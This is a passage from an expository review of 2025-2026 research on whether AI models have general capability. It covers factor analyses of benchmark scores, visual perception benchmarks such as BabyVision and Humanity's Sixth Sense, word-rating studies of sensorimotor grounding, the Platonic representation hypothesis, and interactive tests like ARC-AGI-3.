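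*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* corrects for this by fitting a straight line to each test's scores over time and analysing how far each model lies above or below the line. This reduces the first factor's share from 90% to 77%. A similar correction by Zhu, using a slightly different measure, reduced it from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the estimate is so uncertain that the true change could be anything from a small rise to a fall of 33 points. A large factor remains in both cases. The correction may remove too much, because newer models are more able and removing the effect of date also removes some of that improvement.

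The "fall" in the paper's title refers to a separate claim, that the first factor has weakened over time. It accounted for 92% of the variance in five tests among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among those released in the following six months. For the period after that, it accounted for 64% of the variance in four tests. According to the paper, this happened because developers had all been training larger versions of much the same model and then began to specialise in areas such as long reasoning, programming and tool use.

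The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The figures of 92% and 77% are based on seven models each, and the 64% on four, too few for any statistical test, as the paper acknowledges. With seven models, an observed correlation of 0.8 is compatible with a true correlation from about 0.1 to 0.97. Average scores also rose from 59% to 80% between the first two periods. As models approach full marks, their scores bunch together, which can weaken correlations even if the models' abilities have not changed.

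The paper also reports that most of the correlations left after removing the general factor are negative, averaging −0.24, and concludes that models gain some abilities at the expense of others. But the calculation would produce negative correlations even without such a trade-off. Subtracting what five tests have in common leaves remainders that must roughly cancel out, so when one is positive the others tend to be negative. With equal weights, the average correlation between five such remainders is −1/4, almost exactly the paper's figure. The pattern among the remainders is more informative. Competition mathematics and graduate science were still positively correlated, as were school arithmetic and programming, which suggests two narrower abilities beneath the general one.

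### One ability, or many that developers improve together

A factor that survives these corrections could still arise in two ways, which Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves them all. In the contingent case, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. The scores would look nearly the same either way. The difference matters for generalisation because only in the deep case should a model do well at something its developers never worked on.

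Epoch AI found a hint of the contingent case, in which scores rise together because developers work on many areas at once, in a second, weaker dimension of variation in test scores. The models at one end, nearly all versions of Claude, were good at operating computers but comparatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on programming and similar work, and excelling at that had not made Claude excel at mathematics. The pattern was barely distinguishable from chance, and the weakness in mathematics did not last. By September 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8% on FrontierMath Tier 4, more than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and in November Claude found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Either extra work on mathematics or a general improvement could explain this.

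Scores can rise unevenly from one model to another. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports a rise from 22.4% to 64.6% on Terminal-Bench Science, but only from 59.9% to 60.3% on LifeSciBench, another science test. GPT-6 Astra also scores higher than Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath Tier 4 (97.6% to 87.8%) but lower on Humanity's Last Exam (57.2% to 65.0%). A general factor can separate weak models from strong ones very well and still poorly predict which of two leading models is better at a given task.

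Training experiments are better evidence than correlations of whether gains carry over between areas, because researchers change one thing and observe what follows. The few results so far conflict. Spiesberger and colleagues found that practice on reworded questions did not carry over to related benchmarks, while Kimi Team found that scores on a text-only test improved after training on visual tasks. Some abilities probably carry over, while developers have to train others separately.

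### What a general factor leaves out

A general factor describes how models differ from one another, not how able any of them is. The models that Ilić and Gignac studied got only 18% of the GSM8K school arithmetic problems right on average, and 49% across all twelve tests, yet they had a stronger general factor than people do. Researchers have found general factors in orangutans, dogs and deer. A hundred identical models that could do everything would have no general factor, because their scores would not vary.

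For the same reason, the method can't detect an ability that every model lacks. If all the models score zero on a test, the test has no variance and drops out of the analysis. A high factor score therefore means that a model is better than other models across the chosen tests. To establish human-level generality, researchers would need to compare models with people across the tasks that people can do.

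The choice of tests is narrow. None of Ilić and Gignac's twelve tests measured spatial ability, a standard part of human intelligence tests, so they declined to call their factor "artificial general intelligence". They also left open whether it measures intelligence or only achievement, meaning what the models have already learned. Zhu left the one test with images out of the main analysis because too few models had taken it. When Epoch AI used a more varied collection, which included video, operating a computer and playing a factory-building game, the first dimension accounted for only about half of the variance. Many of the scores in that collection were estimates, because most models had not taken most of the tests. Still, the smaller share is consistent with the factor's strength partly reflecting how similar the tests are.

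Haznitrama and colleagues tested an ability that standard benchmarks may miss. They gave models visual puzzles that involve working out the missing picture in a grid. The models' scores on these puzzles had almost no correlation (0.09) with their average on standard benchmarks, although the sample was at most ten models. The study's three kinds of test, taken together, had a correlation of 0.86 with that average, so standard benchmarks predict some unfamiliar tests well and others hardly at all.

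None of the test batteries in these studies includes a physical task. Even GDPval, which samples real occupations, covers only those done mostly on a computer. People's scores on pencil-and-paper tests predict their performance in many jobs, including some manual ones, but everyone who takes such a test can already control their own body or has at least learned about the world through one. Nobody can assume the same of a model. A model's score on the general factor predicts its performance on another exam much better than it predicts whether the model could fold a towel with robot arms.

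## Whether models that take in images see what people see

Exams can miss basic visual abilities, such as seeing where a towel's edges are, which a robot must do to fold it. Models that take in images do well on university questions with diagrams, yet they make mistakes about simple pictures that most people would not make. The best models of late 2026 make fewer of these mistakes than earlier ones, and one model now matches people on a test of spatial layout. The size of the remaining gap depends heavily on the test used to measure it.

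### Puzzles for small children

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) wrote the 388 questions in *BabyVision*, using 22 types of puzzle from textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development. They discarded images that required much reading or cultural knowledge. Sixteen adults with university degrees answered 94.1% of the questions correctly. The best model tested in January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%, and GPT-5.2 came second with 34.4%. Scores differed widely between question types, and a few examples appear below.

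| Type of puzzle | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observing lines that cross | 100% | 83.3% | 55.6% |
| Finding the rule in a pattern | 100% | 67.9% | 67.9% |
| Mazes | 95.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
| Counting stacked blocks, some hidden | 100% | 20.5% | 15.9% |
| Finding two identical shapes | 80.0% | 14.7% | 8.8% |
| Matching the ends of tangled lines | 89.5% | 13.2% | 31.6% |

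Each type has only about 18 questions on average, so the score in any single row is a rough estimate. Both models did fairly well on puzzles whose rule can be put into words, such as "the shape turns a quarter to the right each time", and badly on most puzzles that depend on an exact shape or path. Puzzles with crossing lines were an exception, especially for Gemini 3 Pro, which did better on them than on patterns.

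The comparison with children is based on much less evidence. Chen, Xie and colleagues gave 20 of the questions to children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12, with 20 children from one school in each age group. Most models scored below the average three-year-old. Gemini 3 Pro scored above the three-year-olds but about 20 percentage points, or four questions, below the six-year-olds.

*KidVis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap with 500 multiple-choice questions. GPT-5 scored 67.3 out of 100, while children aged six and seven averaged 95.3. The study tested only three children, too few to show what is typical of that age, but the adults' scores on BabyVision suggest that people generally find such puzzles easy. GPT-5 was weakest at following paths (48) and strongest at visual memory (82). Models also tended to report what is typical instead of what the picture showed. For example, when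 shown a cat with five legs, they often answered that it had four.

### One puzzle and the proposed cause

In one BabyVision puzzle, winding lines that cross each other connect a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins. The cup's line leads to the blue bin, the newspaper's to the yellow and the apple core's to the green. Gemini 3 Pro matched the cup to the green bin and the apple core to the blue.

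The model's written reasoning gives some idea of what went wrong. It described the cup's line as curving down the left side, running along the bottom and rising to the green bin, and the apple core's line as going left and then down to the blue bin. It then assigned the newspaper to the yellow bin, the only one left, without tracing the line, so that correct answer is not evidence that the model saw anything. Chen, Xie and colleagues conclude that the model switched lines at crossings. If the cup's and apple core's lines cross, one misread crossing could produce both errors, because the two lines would swap ends.

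Chen, Xie and colleagues blame the compression of images into something close to language. The explanation runs roughly as follows:

1. Software turns the image into a limited number of tokens, each of which stands for a whole square of pixels.
2. Training mostly rewards the model for predicting words. People who write about a picture might mention "three tangled lines" but would hardly ever describe the course of each one, so training does little to preserve it.
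3. Two shapes that people would describe in the same words can therefore end up with nearly the same tokens.
4. The model then reasons in words about whatever is left. In another puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro had to choose the piece that fits a gap. It compared the pieces by whether they had a "shoulder" or a narrow "neck", and picked the wrong one. If the tokens don't contain the exact outline, no amount of reasoning will bring it back.

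Wang and colleagues suggest that the damage may start earlier, when the software cuts the image into patches, which breaks up continuous lines.

This account is plausible, but it combines two claims that the puzzles don't separate. One is that detail disappears before reasoning starts. The other is that the detail reaches the model, which then describes it badly. A model could represent the cup's line completely and still lose its place while describing the route.

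Cutting images into patches cannot be a fixed barrier either. Nearly all models that take in images do this, yet Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.3% on crossing lines while several other models scored zero. Something else about how developers built or trained Gemini must explain the difference.

Models that can draw their answers should do better if the main problem is putting shapes into words. Chen, Xie and colleagues adapted 280 of the questions for image generators, which had to mark the solution on the picture. The best of the three generators got 18.3% right, and all three scored zero on mazes and on connecting lines. Image generators differ from chatbots in many ways, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of drawing, but it suggests that letting models draw their answers doesn't easily solve the problem.

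Wang and colleagues also found no steady improvement with size. Versions of the open model Qwen3-VL with 4, 8 and 30 billion parameters scored 34.3, 38.6 and 36.3. They call this a paradox and suggest that a stronger language model "over-reasons" simple perceptual tasks. But on 500 questions, chance alone moves a score by about two points, so it could account for the fall from 38.6 to 36.3. It is more interesting that a much larger model did hardly any better, because this fits the idea that the problem lies outside the model's language part.

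### Inferring what a picture does not show

The puzzles test whether a model can perceive what is in a picture. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether it can also infer things the picture doesn't show, such as what has just happened, what somebody intends or whether an object would fit. The data company Scale AI and the AI company Elorian built the benchmark from 288 images and 234 silent video clips. Reviewers rejected a task if an enlarged crop would make the answer obvious, if it required expert knowledge, or if they did not all agree on the answer. The final benchmark includes 522 of the 3,466 tasks that people wrote.

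Twenty people scored 93.1%, while the best of the 25 models in the paper, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%. Scale Labs, which publishes Scale AI's leaderboards, has since listed Gemini 4 Argon ahead with 55.4%, but each score has a margin of error of about four points.

Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) gives some of the questions that GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each got wrong on all three attempts. One question is whether two more white books would fit on a long shelf of law journals shown in an image. They would fit in the existing gaps, but the models answered that there was too little space. Another is whether the chains are bearing the load in an image of horses pulling ploughs. The chains are taut, but the models described them as slack. A third is which side of a painting a traveller entered from. The answer key gives the bottom edge, and the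 models answered "the lower-left side", which looks more like a near miss than a failure to see.

The human score is high partly because reviewers kept only tasks on which they all agreed, so other people were likely to agree too. The experts' score on GPQA Diamond benefited from the choice of questions in a similar way. Models also saw less of some videos than people did. Most models received at most 500 still frames, or about one every three seconds in the longest clip, which lasts 28 minutes. Some were limited to 50 or 100 frames. Raising the limit from 10 frames to 500 improved GPT-6 Astra's score on the video tasks by 17.9 points. But the limit can't explain the whole gap between people and models, since GPT-6 Astra scored only 55.6% on still images, where people scored 94.1%.

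Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause. They attributed 53% to perception of visible properties, such as size or the direction someone faces, and 41% to inference about things the picture doesn't show. About 5% came from faulty logic applied to correct facts. The split between perception and inference depends on how the largest cause is classified. That cause, at 21%, was overlooking a decisive visual cue, which they counted as a failure of inference. If it is counted as perception instead, perception accounts for about 74% of the errors and inference for about 20%.

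When at least five of the models failed a task, typically 80% of those failed for the same reason. Misjudging size or fit caused 62% of the errors on questions about whether something was physically possible, such as whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars. Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues had predicted in 2020 that judging whether a car fits through a tunnel would require perception. Models can now take in images, but they still often get such questions wrong.

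### What zooming and longer reasoning repair

If compression loses detail, zooming in should recover some of it. In a model like Gemma 3, a region a quarter as wide and a quarter as high as the image gets 16 of the image's 256 tokens. If the software crops that region and enlarges it to full size, it gets all 256.

Guo and colleagues ran four models in harnesses that let the models inspect the images repeatedly. A harness is the software around a model that determines what it can use. On 388 of the tasks, Claude Opus 5's score rose from 30.8% to 51.3% and Claude Fable 5.1's from 41.2% to 57.7%. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 59.3%. The table shows the four models' combined errors of each kind, without and with the harnesses.

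| Cause of error | One look | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong object, person or role | 181 | 147 |
| Missed cue | 154 | 110 |
| Wrong size or fit | 137 | 105 |
| Wrong facing direction | 117 | 93 |
| Overlap in the picture mistaken for alignment in depth | 102 | 101 |
| All causes | 944 | 759 |

Zooming therefore removed about a fifth of the errors, and almost none of those about depth. Guo and colleagues explain that enlarging a flat image can't recover the lost third dimension. But people judged depth correctly from the same flat images, so perspective, shadows and the sizes of familiar objects must provide enough information. The models had that information but did not use it well. This failure differs from losing detail in compression, and higher resolution alone is unlikely to fix it.

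Claude Opus 5 also produced more reasoning with the harness, about 44,000 tokens per task compared with about 2,900 without it, so some of the gain may have come from thinking for longer rather than from the tools. Without tools, more reasoning had mixed effects. When the scores for each kind of task are weighted by the number of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from about 40% at medium effort to 50% at maximum, while Claude Opus 5.5's rose only from about 43% to 45% at the highest setting tested. Guo and colleagues stress that GPT-6 Astra got 14 points worse at working out past events when they raised its effort by one level, but that result comes from one attempt at each of 50 tasks, so it could easily be chance.

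Inspecting an image more does not always help either. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tests models on 161 questions about scientific images, which they answer using code and inspection tools. The best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, scores 64%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 uses its tools 3.6 times as often as GPT-6.1 Sol, but the two score almost the same, 60% and 59%. Guo and colleagues likewise found that failed runs took more steps than successful ones, and that models sometimes abandoned a correct first impression as they kept reasoning.

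### Answering without the image

A model can also answer a visual question correctly without the image. Researchers check for this with an image-free control, which gives the model only the question. Chen, Xie and colleagues cite a 2024 study, MMStar, which found that models could score 42.9% on MMMU's university questions without the images. GPT-4V's early score with the images was 56%.

A model can earn marks on MMMU without using the images. Most of the questions are multiple choice, so it can guess, and if it knows the subject it can rule out implausible options. It may also have seen some of the questions in training. Even when the image is necessary, a good verbal description would often be enough. Guo and colleagues make this point about MMMU and Humanity's Last Exam, where the image supplies facts and the difficulty lies in reasoning from them. A model can therefore do very well on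 such tests even if it perceives images poorly. Chen, Xie and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.8% on MMMU, nearly twice its score on BabyVision.

The control also allows a rough correction. Suppose a model answers 45% of questions correctly without the images and 85% with them. If the images never mislead it on questions it got right without them, it answers 40 of every 55 remaining questions correctly, or about 73%. This is a better estimate than 85% of how well the model does when it needs the images.

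GPT-6 Astra's score on Humanity's Sixth Sense fell from 53.6% to 6.6% when Guo and colleagues removed the images and videos. Without them, it answered only 4 of the 522 tasks correctly on all three attempts, and most of its successes were on questions with two possible answers. This shows that the test requires visual input. It also counts against the view that the models ignore images and only produce likely text, because about 47 percentage points of the score depend on the images and videos.

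### Floor plans from photographs

People no longer lead on every visual test. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, a model has to draw an apartment's floor plan from about 20 interior photographs. It does this for 50 apartments in a row, with a notepad for recording what it learns. Gemini 4 Carbon scores 0.586, the same as the human score, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect.

Before this rescaling, half of the score depends on which rooms connect to which. Jaccard similarity measures this by dividing the number of connections the two plans share by the number that appear in either. If the apartment has six connections and the model draws six, four of them correct, the plans share four out of eight and the similarity is 0.5. Most of the other half depends on the number of rooms and doors and how the doors are distributed. A mirror image of the correct plan gets the full score.

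A model could therefore match people on this test with a poor sense of distance and shape, as long as it worked out which rooms connect, for example that the kitchen opens onto the hall. These connections are easy to put into words, unlike the path of a tangled line. The human baseline is also weak because it covers only 12 of the 50 apartments, and the human score of 0.586 suggests that people find the task hard too. Still, recognising the same doorway in two photographs is real spatial reasoning. Claude Opus 4.8 scored only 0.145 on this test, so later models have learned to do something that earlier ones mostly could not.

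### Whether the gap is closing

BabyVision's published scores describe models from January 2026, which developers have since replaced. The other two benchmarks allow a comparison across several generations.

| | Humanity's Sixth Sense | Blueprint-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.5% | 0.145 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.5% | 0.304 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.6% | 0.512 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.0% | 0.336 |
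| GPT-6 Sol | 31.2% | 0.369 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.6% | 0.497 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 55.4% | 0.544 |
| People | 93.1% | 0.586 |

The gap between models and people is narrowing on both Humanity's Sixth Sense and Blueprint-Bench 2. On Humanity's Sixth Sense, Claude Opus 4.8 was about 70 points behind people, and Claude Opus 5.5 was 48.5 points behind. Training on the questions is unlikely to explain this improvement because they were new in October 2026, although some of the images were already on the web. The improvement is uneven, since GPT-6 Sol hardly differs from GPT-5.6 Sol, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that models of this kind have reached a limit in vision. On Blueprint-Bench 2, the line Andon Labs fitted to the best scores rises by 0.04 a month.

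Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers that 18 models gave on *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), and longer reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. The Google DeepMind test has 544 easy questions, some in text alone and some with images, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, which makes the gap with people look almost closed. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently on groups of four related questions. That is close to what scattered errors would produce, since a model that gets each question right 97% of the time, independently, will get all four right about 89% of the time.

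The three benchmarks give different results partly because their designers chose different kinds of questions. Kelly and colleagues wanted questions so simple that any failure would be surprising, whereas Guo and colleagues excluded any that could be answered by looking more closely. A model can count mugs almost perfectly and still misjudge whether a book fits on a shelf. The results are more consistent about which abilities lag behind. Models perform almost as well as people when a short description, such as a list of connected rooms, captures what matters in the picture, and are furthest behind when the answer depends on an exact path, a size or a depth.

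A machine needs sizes and depths to put a folded towel on a narrow shelf. A person who misjudges the shelf can feel for the edge, but a model working from a photograph can only process the same photograph again.

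## Whether words and pictures teach what touch and movement teach

Feeling for the edge of a shelf also teaches a person about shelves, for instance that metal ones are cold and wire ones leave marks on a towel. People write some of this down, so a model can learn it without touching anything. Researchers have tried to measure how much models learn this way, mostly by asking them about words. The results concern what the models represent rather than what they can do.

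### Ratings of thousands of words

Psychologists study what words mean to people by collecting ratings. A volunteer might rate how pleasant the word "flower" is, how much people experience a flower by smelling it, or how much they do so with actions of the torso. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, gave such questions to four models and compared the answers with ratings from more than 4,000 people. The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, and PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 from Google. The study covered about 4,442 words and 18 features:

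- **General features (7):** pleasantness, excitement, feeling of control, size, gender association, concreteness, and ease of imagining.
- **Senses (6):** sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell, and sensations inside the body.
- **Movement (5):** actions of the hands and arms, feet and legs, mouth and throat, torso, and the rest of the head.

GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's average ratings at 0.93 for both pleasantness and concreteness, 0.76 for touch, and 0.66 for the hands and arms. The decline is not entirely consistent, since the correlation for feeling of control was only 0.63.

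People also disagree with one another, more about some features than others, so Xu and colleagues checked whether each model agreed with individual people as closely as those people agreed with each other. For each model, the table gives the number of features on which they found no credible evidence that the model did worse.

| Model | General features (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
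| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

On touch, sight and the hands and arms, GPT-4 agreed with individuals better than they agreed with one another. A model that had learned only the average opinion would pass this test easily, because averaging removes much of the effect of personal quirks. If two people's ratings typically correlate at 0.36, the average of a large group will correlate with each person's at about 0.6 (the square root of 0.36). This makes it more striking that the other three models failed on every sense and every kind of movement.

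The ratings can also show how similar words are to one another for a model. Pasta and roses both smell strongly, but pasta is closer to noodles when all the senses are combined. On this measure, OpenAI's models were almost as close to people for the senses as for general features, but much further away for movement. Google's models were about equally far from people for the senses and for movement, so the finding that movement comes last depends partly on which company's models are tested.

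Xu and colleagues suggest two reasons why movement might be hard to learn from text. People may describe their movements less often than what they see and hear, or concepts of movement may depend more on having moved. More text could solve the first problem but not the second, and ratings alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

### What training with images changed

GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images and text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 were trained on text alone. Xu and colleagues measured how strongly each of the 18 features correlated with sight in people's ratings. The correlation was 0.69 for ease of imagining and 0.01 for taste. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the features most strongly correlated with sight, and the strength of that correlation explained about 70% of the variation in its improvement. It explained only 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement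 over PaLM 2.

Touch is related to sight, so pictures may teach a model something about how things feel. For example, a photograph of a cactus's spines suggests that it would hurt to touch. But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in much more than its exposure to images, and OpenAI has not published enough about either model to isolate the effect of the images.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) tried a closer comparison in *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings*. They had GPT-4 and the newer GPT-4o, which also handles sound and video, rate how strongly each of 3,611 words relates to each of six senses, and repeated the ratings ten times. The last column of the table shows how closely the average ratings from two groups of ten people agreed.

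| Sense | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Two groups of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Touch | −0.10 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Sight | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Inside the body | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Smell | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Taste | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

People agree with each other about smell and taste no better than the larger models agree with them, so the models' low figures for those senses don't indicate a special weakness. GPT-4o was worse than GPT-4 on sight and no better on hearing, although it takes in more kinds of media. It also tended to exaggerate its ratings. For "teatime", it rated touch 2.9 out of 5 and taste 4.4, while people gave 1.29 and 2.67.

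Lee and colleagues assume that the two models are of similar size, but GPT-4o cost a twelfth as much per word of input, so it may well be smaller. A clean test would be to train the same model twice, once with images and once without, but neither study could do that with commercial systems.

All these models are old by the standards of late 2026. Xu and colleagues also checked DeepSeek-V3, an open model from December 2024, and found it comparable to GPT-4. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) tested 21 leading and open models by comparing the properties that people and models listed for a concept, instead of their ratings of it. It found a large and consistent gap between people and models in how they ground abstract concepts, the kind of meaning on which the models' ratings had looked best. One possible reason is that a rating scale names the relevant sense or feeling, whereas listing properties gives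 no such cue. The same study found features related to the senses, internal states and social life inside two Gemma 3 models, so the models may represent more of this information than their answers show.

### Correct language and the use of language

A model can write a grammatical sentence about cacti that is factually wrong. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between formal and functional competence. Formal competence is knowledge of the rules and patterns of a language, such as that "a beautiful five days in New York" is good English and "a days" is not. Functional competence is the ability to use language in the world, which draws on reasoning, factual knowledge, keeping track of a situation, and understanding other people.

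The distinction between language and thought comes from neuroscience. In brain scans, a network of areas, usually in the left hemisphere, responds when people read, hear or produce sentences. It does not respond when they do arithmetic, follow a computer program or work out what someone else is thinking. Brain damage can also impair one ability without the other. Some people with severe aphasia have lost nearly all language but can still reason about cause and effect. People with semantic dementia can keep speaking while losing knowledge of the things their words refer to, and may no longer know that pumpkins are typically orange, even when tested with pictures.

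Semantic dementia is a closer parallel than aphasia to the worry about models, because it shows that fluent speech is poor evidence of knowledge. Aphasia is less informative because adults who lose language have already used it to learn about the world. Mahowald and colleagues note that children with late access to language also develop social reasoning late.

"Dissociating language and thought in large language models" (2024) judged that models had nearly mastered formal competence in English but were inconsistent at functional competence. It cited GPT-3's failures at three-digit addition and GPT-4's at arithmetic with larger numbers. Those examples are now dated, since two years later GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all the research-level problems in FrontierMath Tier 4. The paper didn't rule out functional competence, but argued that predicting words seemed insufficient for it and that models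 would need further training or outside tools. Consistent with this, developers have relied increasingly on post-training and on computation at the time of use. The paper also expected success to require separate parts for language and reasoning, either built in or formed during training, and the results alone don't show whether today's models have them.

Even if a model had complete functional competence, we would not know whether words and pictures can teach what touch and movement teach. Functional competence includes talking sensibly about things people can feel, but none of the four abilities that Mahowald and colleagues examined involves moving.

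### Whether text and images lead to the same representation

Some evidence suggests that the source of a model's data matters less than these studies imply. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on one statistical model of reality. On this view, pictures and sentences both reflect the same underlying world, much like the shadows of real objects that prisoners see in Plato's cave, from which the hypothesis takes its name.

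The argument starts from how often things occur together. Suppose kettles appear in 1% of scenes, mugs in 2%, and both in 0.5%. By chance they would appear together in only 0.02% of scenes, so they co-occur 25 times as often as expected. Huh and colleagues show that certain training methods place two items closer together in a network's representation the larger the logarithm of this ratio is. If every caption mentions every kettle and mug in its scene, the ratio is the same in captions as in photographs, so a network trained on text and one trained on pictures would arrange the items identically.

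Real captions leave out most of what a picture shows, and in practice the similarities found by vision models and language models only partly match. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they used a vision model to find the ten most similar images, and a language model to find the ten captions most similar to its own. The score is the share of those ten captions that belong to the ten images. Better language models scored higher, but the best score was only 0.16, compared with about 0.01 by chance. The result for colour was clearer, because the patterns of colour words in text place colours in roughly the same order as human perception does.

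Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that 1,024 images are too few to compare vision and language models reliably. In a collection that small, the nearest match to a car may be any other car, and both models will find it. In a collection of millions, the vision model picks a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model picks a caption about the same make. When the collection was enlarged to 15 million, the agreement score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs trained on the same medium stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. Longer captions improved agreement, but only up to 100 to 250 words, so missing description can't be the whole explanation. The two kinds of model seem to agree on broad categories but arrange the details differently.

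They also found that the link between a language model's ability and its agreement with vision models levels off for recent models on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found that the link continues if the captions are clean and informative, with a correlation of 0.66 between agreement with a vision model and scores on MMLU. Agreement did not correlate with skill at school arithmetic. Agreement scores between text and image models rose above 0.3, still well below the roughly 0.5 for models of the same medium. This study too used samples of 1,024, so its results don't answer the objection about fine detail. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) reports that language models differ in how consistently they represent different captions of one scene, and that correcting for this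 changes which models rank highest.

Two similar arrangements might also have no effect on what the models do. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with a good enough instrument could work out the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't use that information. To find out whether a network uses some information, researchers have to change that information and see whether the network's behaviour changes.

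In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) took a text-only model and found, for each word, the direction of change in the network's internal state that makes the model more likely to produce that word. They then used 1,446 words to fit a rotation from these directions to those of a model that takes in images. When they rotated the difference between the directions for "elephant" and "dog", two words not used in the fit, and added it to the image model's processing of a photograph of a dog, the model answered "elephant". The method also worked on image classifiers that had never trained on text, although people had chosen and named the categories those classifiers learned.

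This is good evidence that text alone can give a model a usable version of a visual category. But telling an elephant from a dog is a very coarse distinction, and the experiment doesn't test finer ones. None of the studies by Huh, Koepke, Herbst or their colleagues compared a language model with one trained on touch or movement. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that touch could convey an object's shape but not its colour, and that models can't converge on information that only one of them has. The weight of a closed box may be an example, since a photograph or caption may give no hint of it.

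### Whether training can ground a model's internal states

The symbol grounding problem has a modern version for neural networks, which compute with vectors instead of symbols. *The Vector Grounding Problem* distinguishes several senses of grounding. An internal state has referential grounding if it is about something in the world, and sensorimotor grounding if it is connected in the right way to perception and action. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) explains that relational grounding concerns only how representations relate to one another. The comparisons of text and image models also measure these relations.

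*The Vector Grounding Problem* argues that referential grounding is the central kind of grounding, and that some language models, particularly those trained on human feedback, already have it because of their causal history. Suppose people learn which balls bounce by bouncing them, then reward a model for correct answers about this. Training strengthens the internal states that lead to correct answers, so those states exist partly because of how real balls behave. On this account, the states are about balls even though the model has had no direct contact with them.

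*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what such grounding achieves if it is not evidence of understanding, which on John Searle's view also requires awareness. That is a fair question about understanding, but a model's word "ball" could refer to balls whatever the answer. The more relevant limit is that referential grounding doesn't provide sensorimotor grounding, since people can refer to electrons without ever having felt one.

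### Catching a ball

Suppose that somebody hits a ball high into the air towards a fielder. If air resistance is ignored and the fielder is standing where the ball will come down, the angle α of the ball above the horizon follows a simple rule:

tan α = *gt* ÷ 2*u*

Here *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *t* is the time since the hit, and *u* is the ball's horizontal speed. Since *g* and *u* don't change, tan α grows at a steady rate. If its growth speeds up, the ball will land behind the fielder, who should run back. If its growth slows down, the ball will land in front of the fielder.

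A language model can state this rule, derive it and explain why a fielder who ran forwards too early missed. Catching the ball takes other abilities, which many children have without being able to state the rule and plenty of physicists lack despite knowing it. A system has to track the angle continuously, notice that its growth is speeding up, run back at a speed its legs can manage, and correct itself from what it sees on the way. A correct decision that comes slightly late is no use, because a ball falling at 20 metres a second travels 2 metres in a tenth of a second.

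It may be possible to put the skill into words. An engineer or a language model could write the rule into a program that controls a robot, and the robot might catch the ball. But the evidence of the ability would then be the catch, which also depends on the robot's cameras and motors and on how quickly the program runs.

Word ratings are even weaker evidence. When Xu and colleagues asked how much the models experienced each word by sensing or moving, the models kept replying that they had no body, so the researchers had to ask what "human beings" experience instead. A model's high rating of "catch" for the hands and arms is therefore accurate about people. Low agreement with human ratings doesn't prove that a machine can't perform an action either, since one built only to catch balls might catch every ball without being able to rate words.

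## Whether the models can learn unfamiliar interactive tasks

Testing whether a model can act requires an environment that responds to its actions. The main test of this kind in 2026 was ARC-AGI-3, a set of small computer games without instructions. The player has to experiment to find out what each action does, which no exam requires.

### How the games work

Each game shows a grid of coloured squares. The player makes a move or clicks somewhere, sees what changes, and has to work out the rules and the goal. The games are turn-based, so the player can think for as long as it likes between moves. Remembered facts are of little use. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the games avoid language and outside knowledge, and assume only "core knowledge", roughly the understanding of objects, space and number that people have from early childhood.

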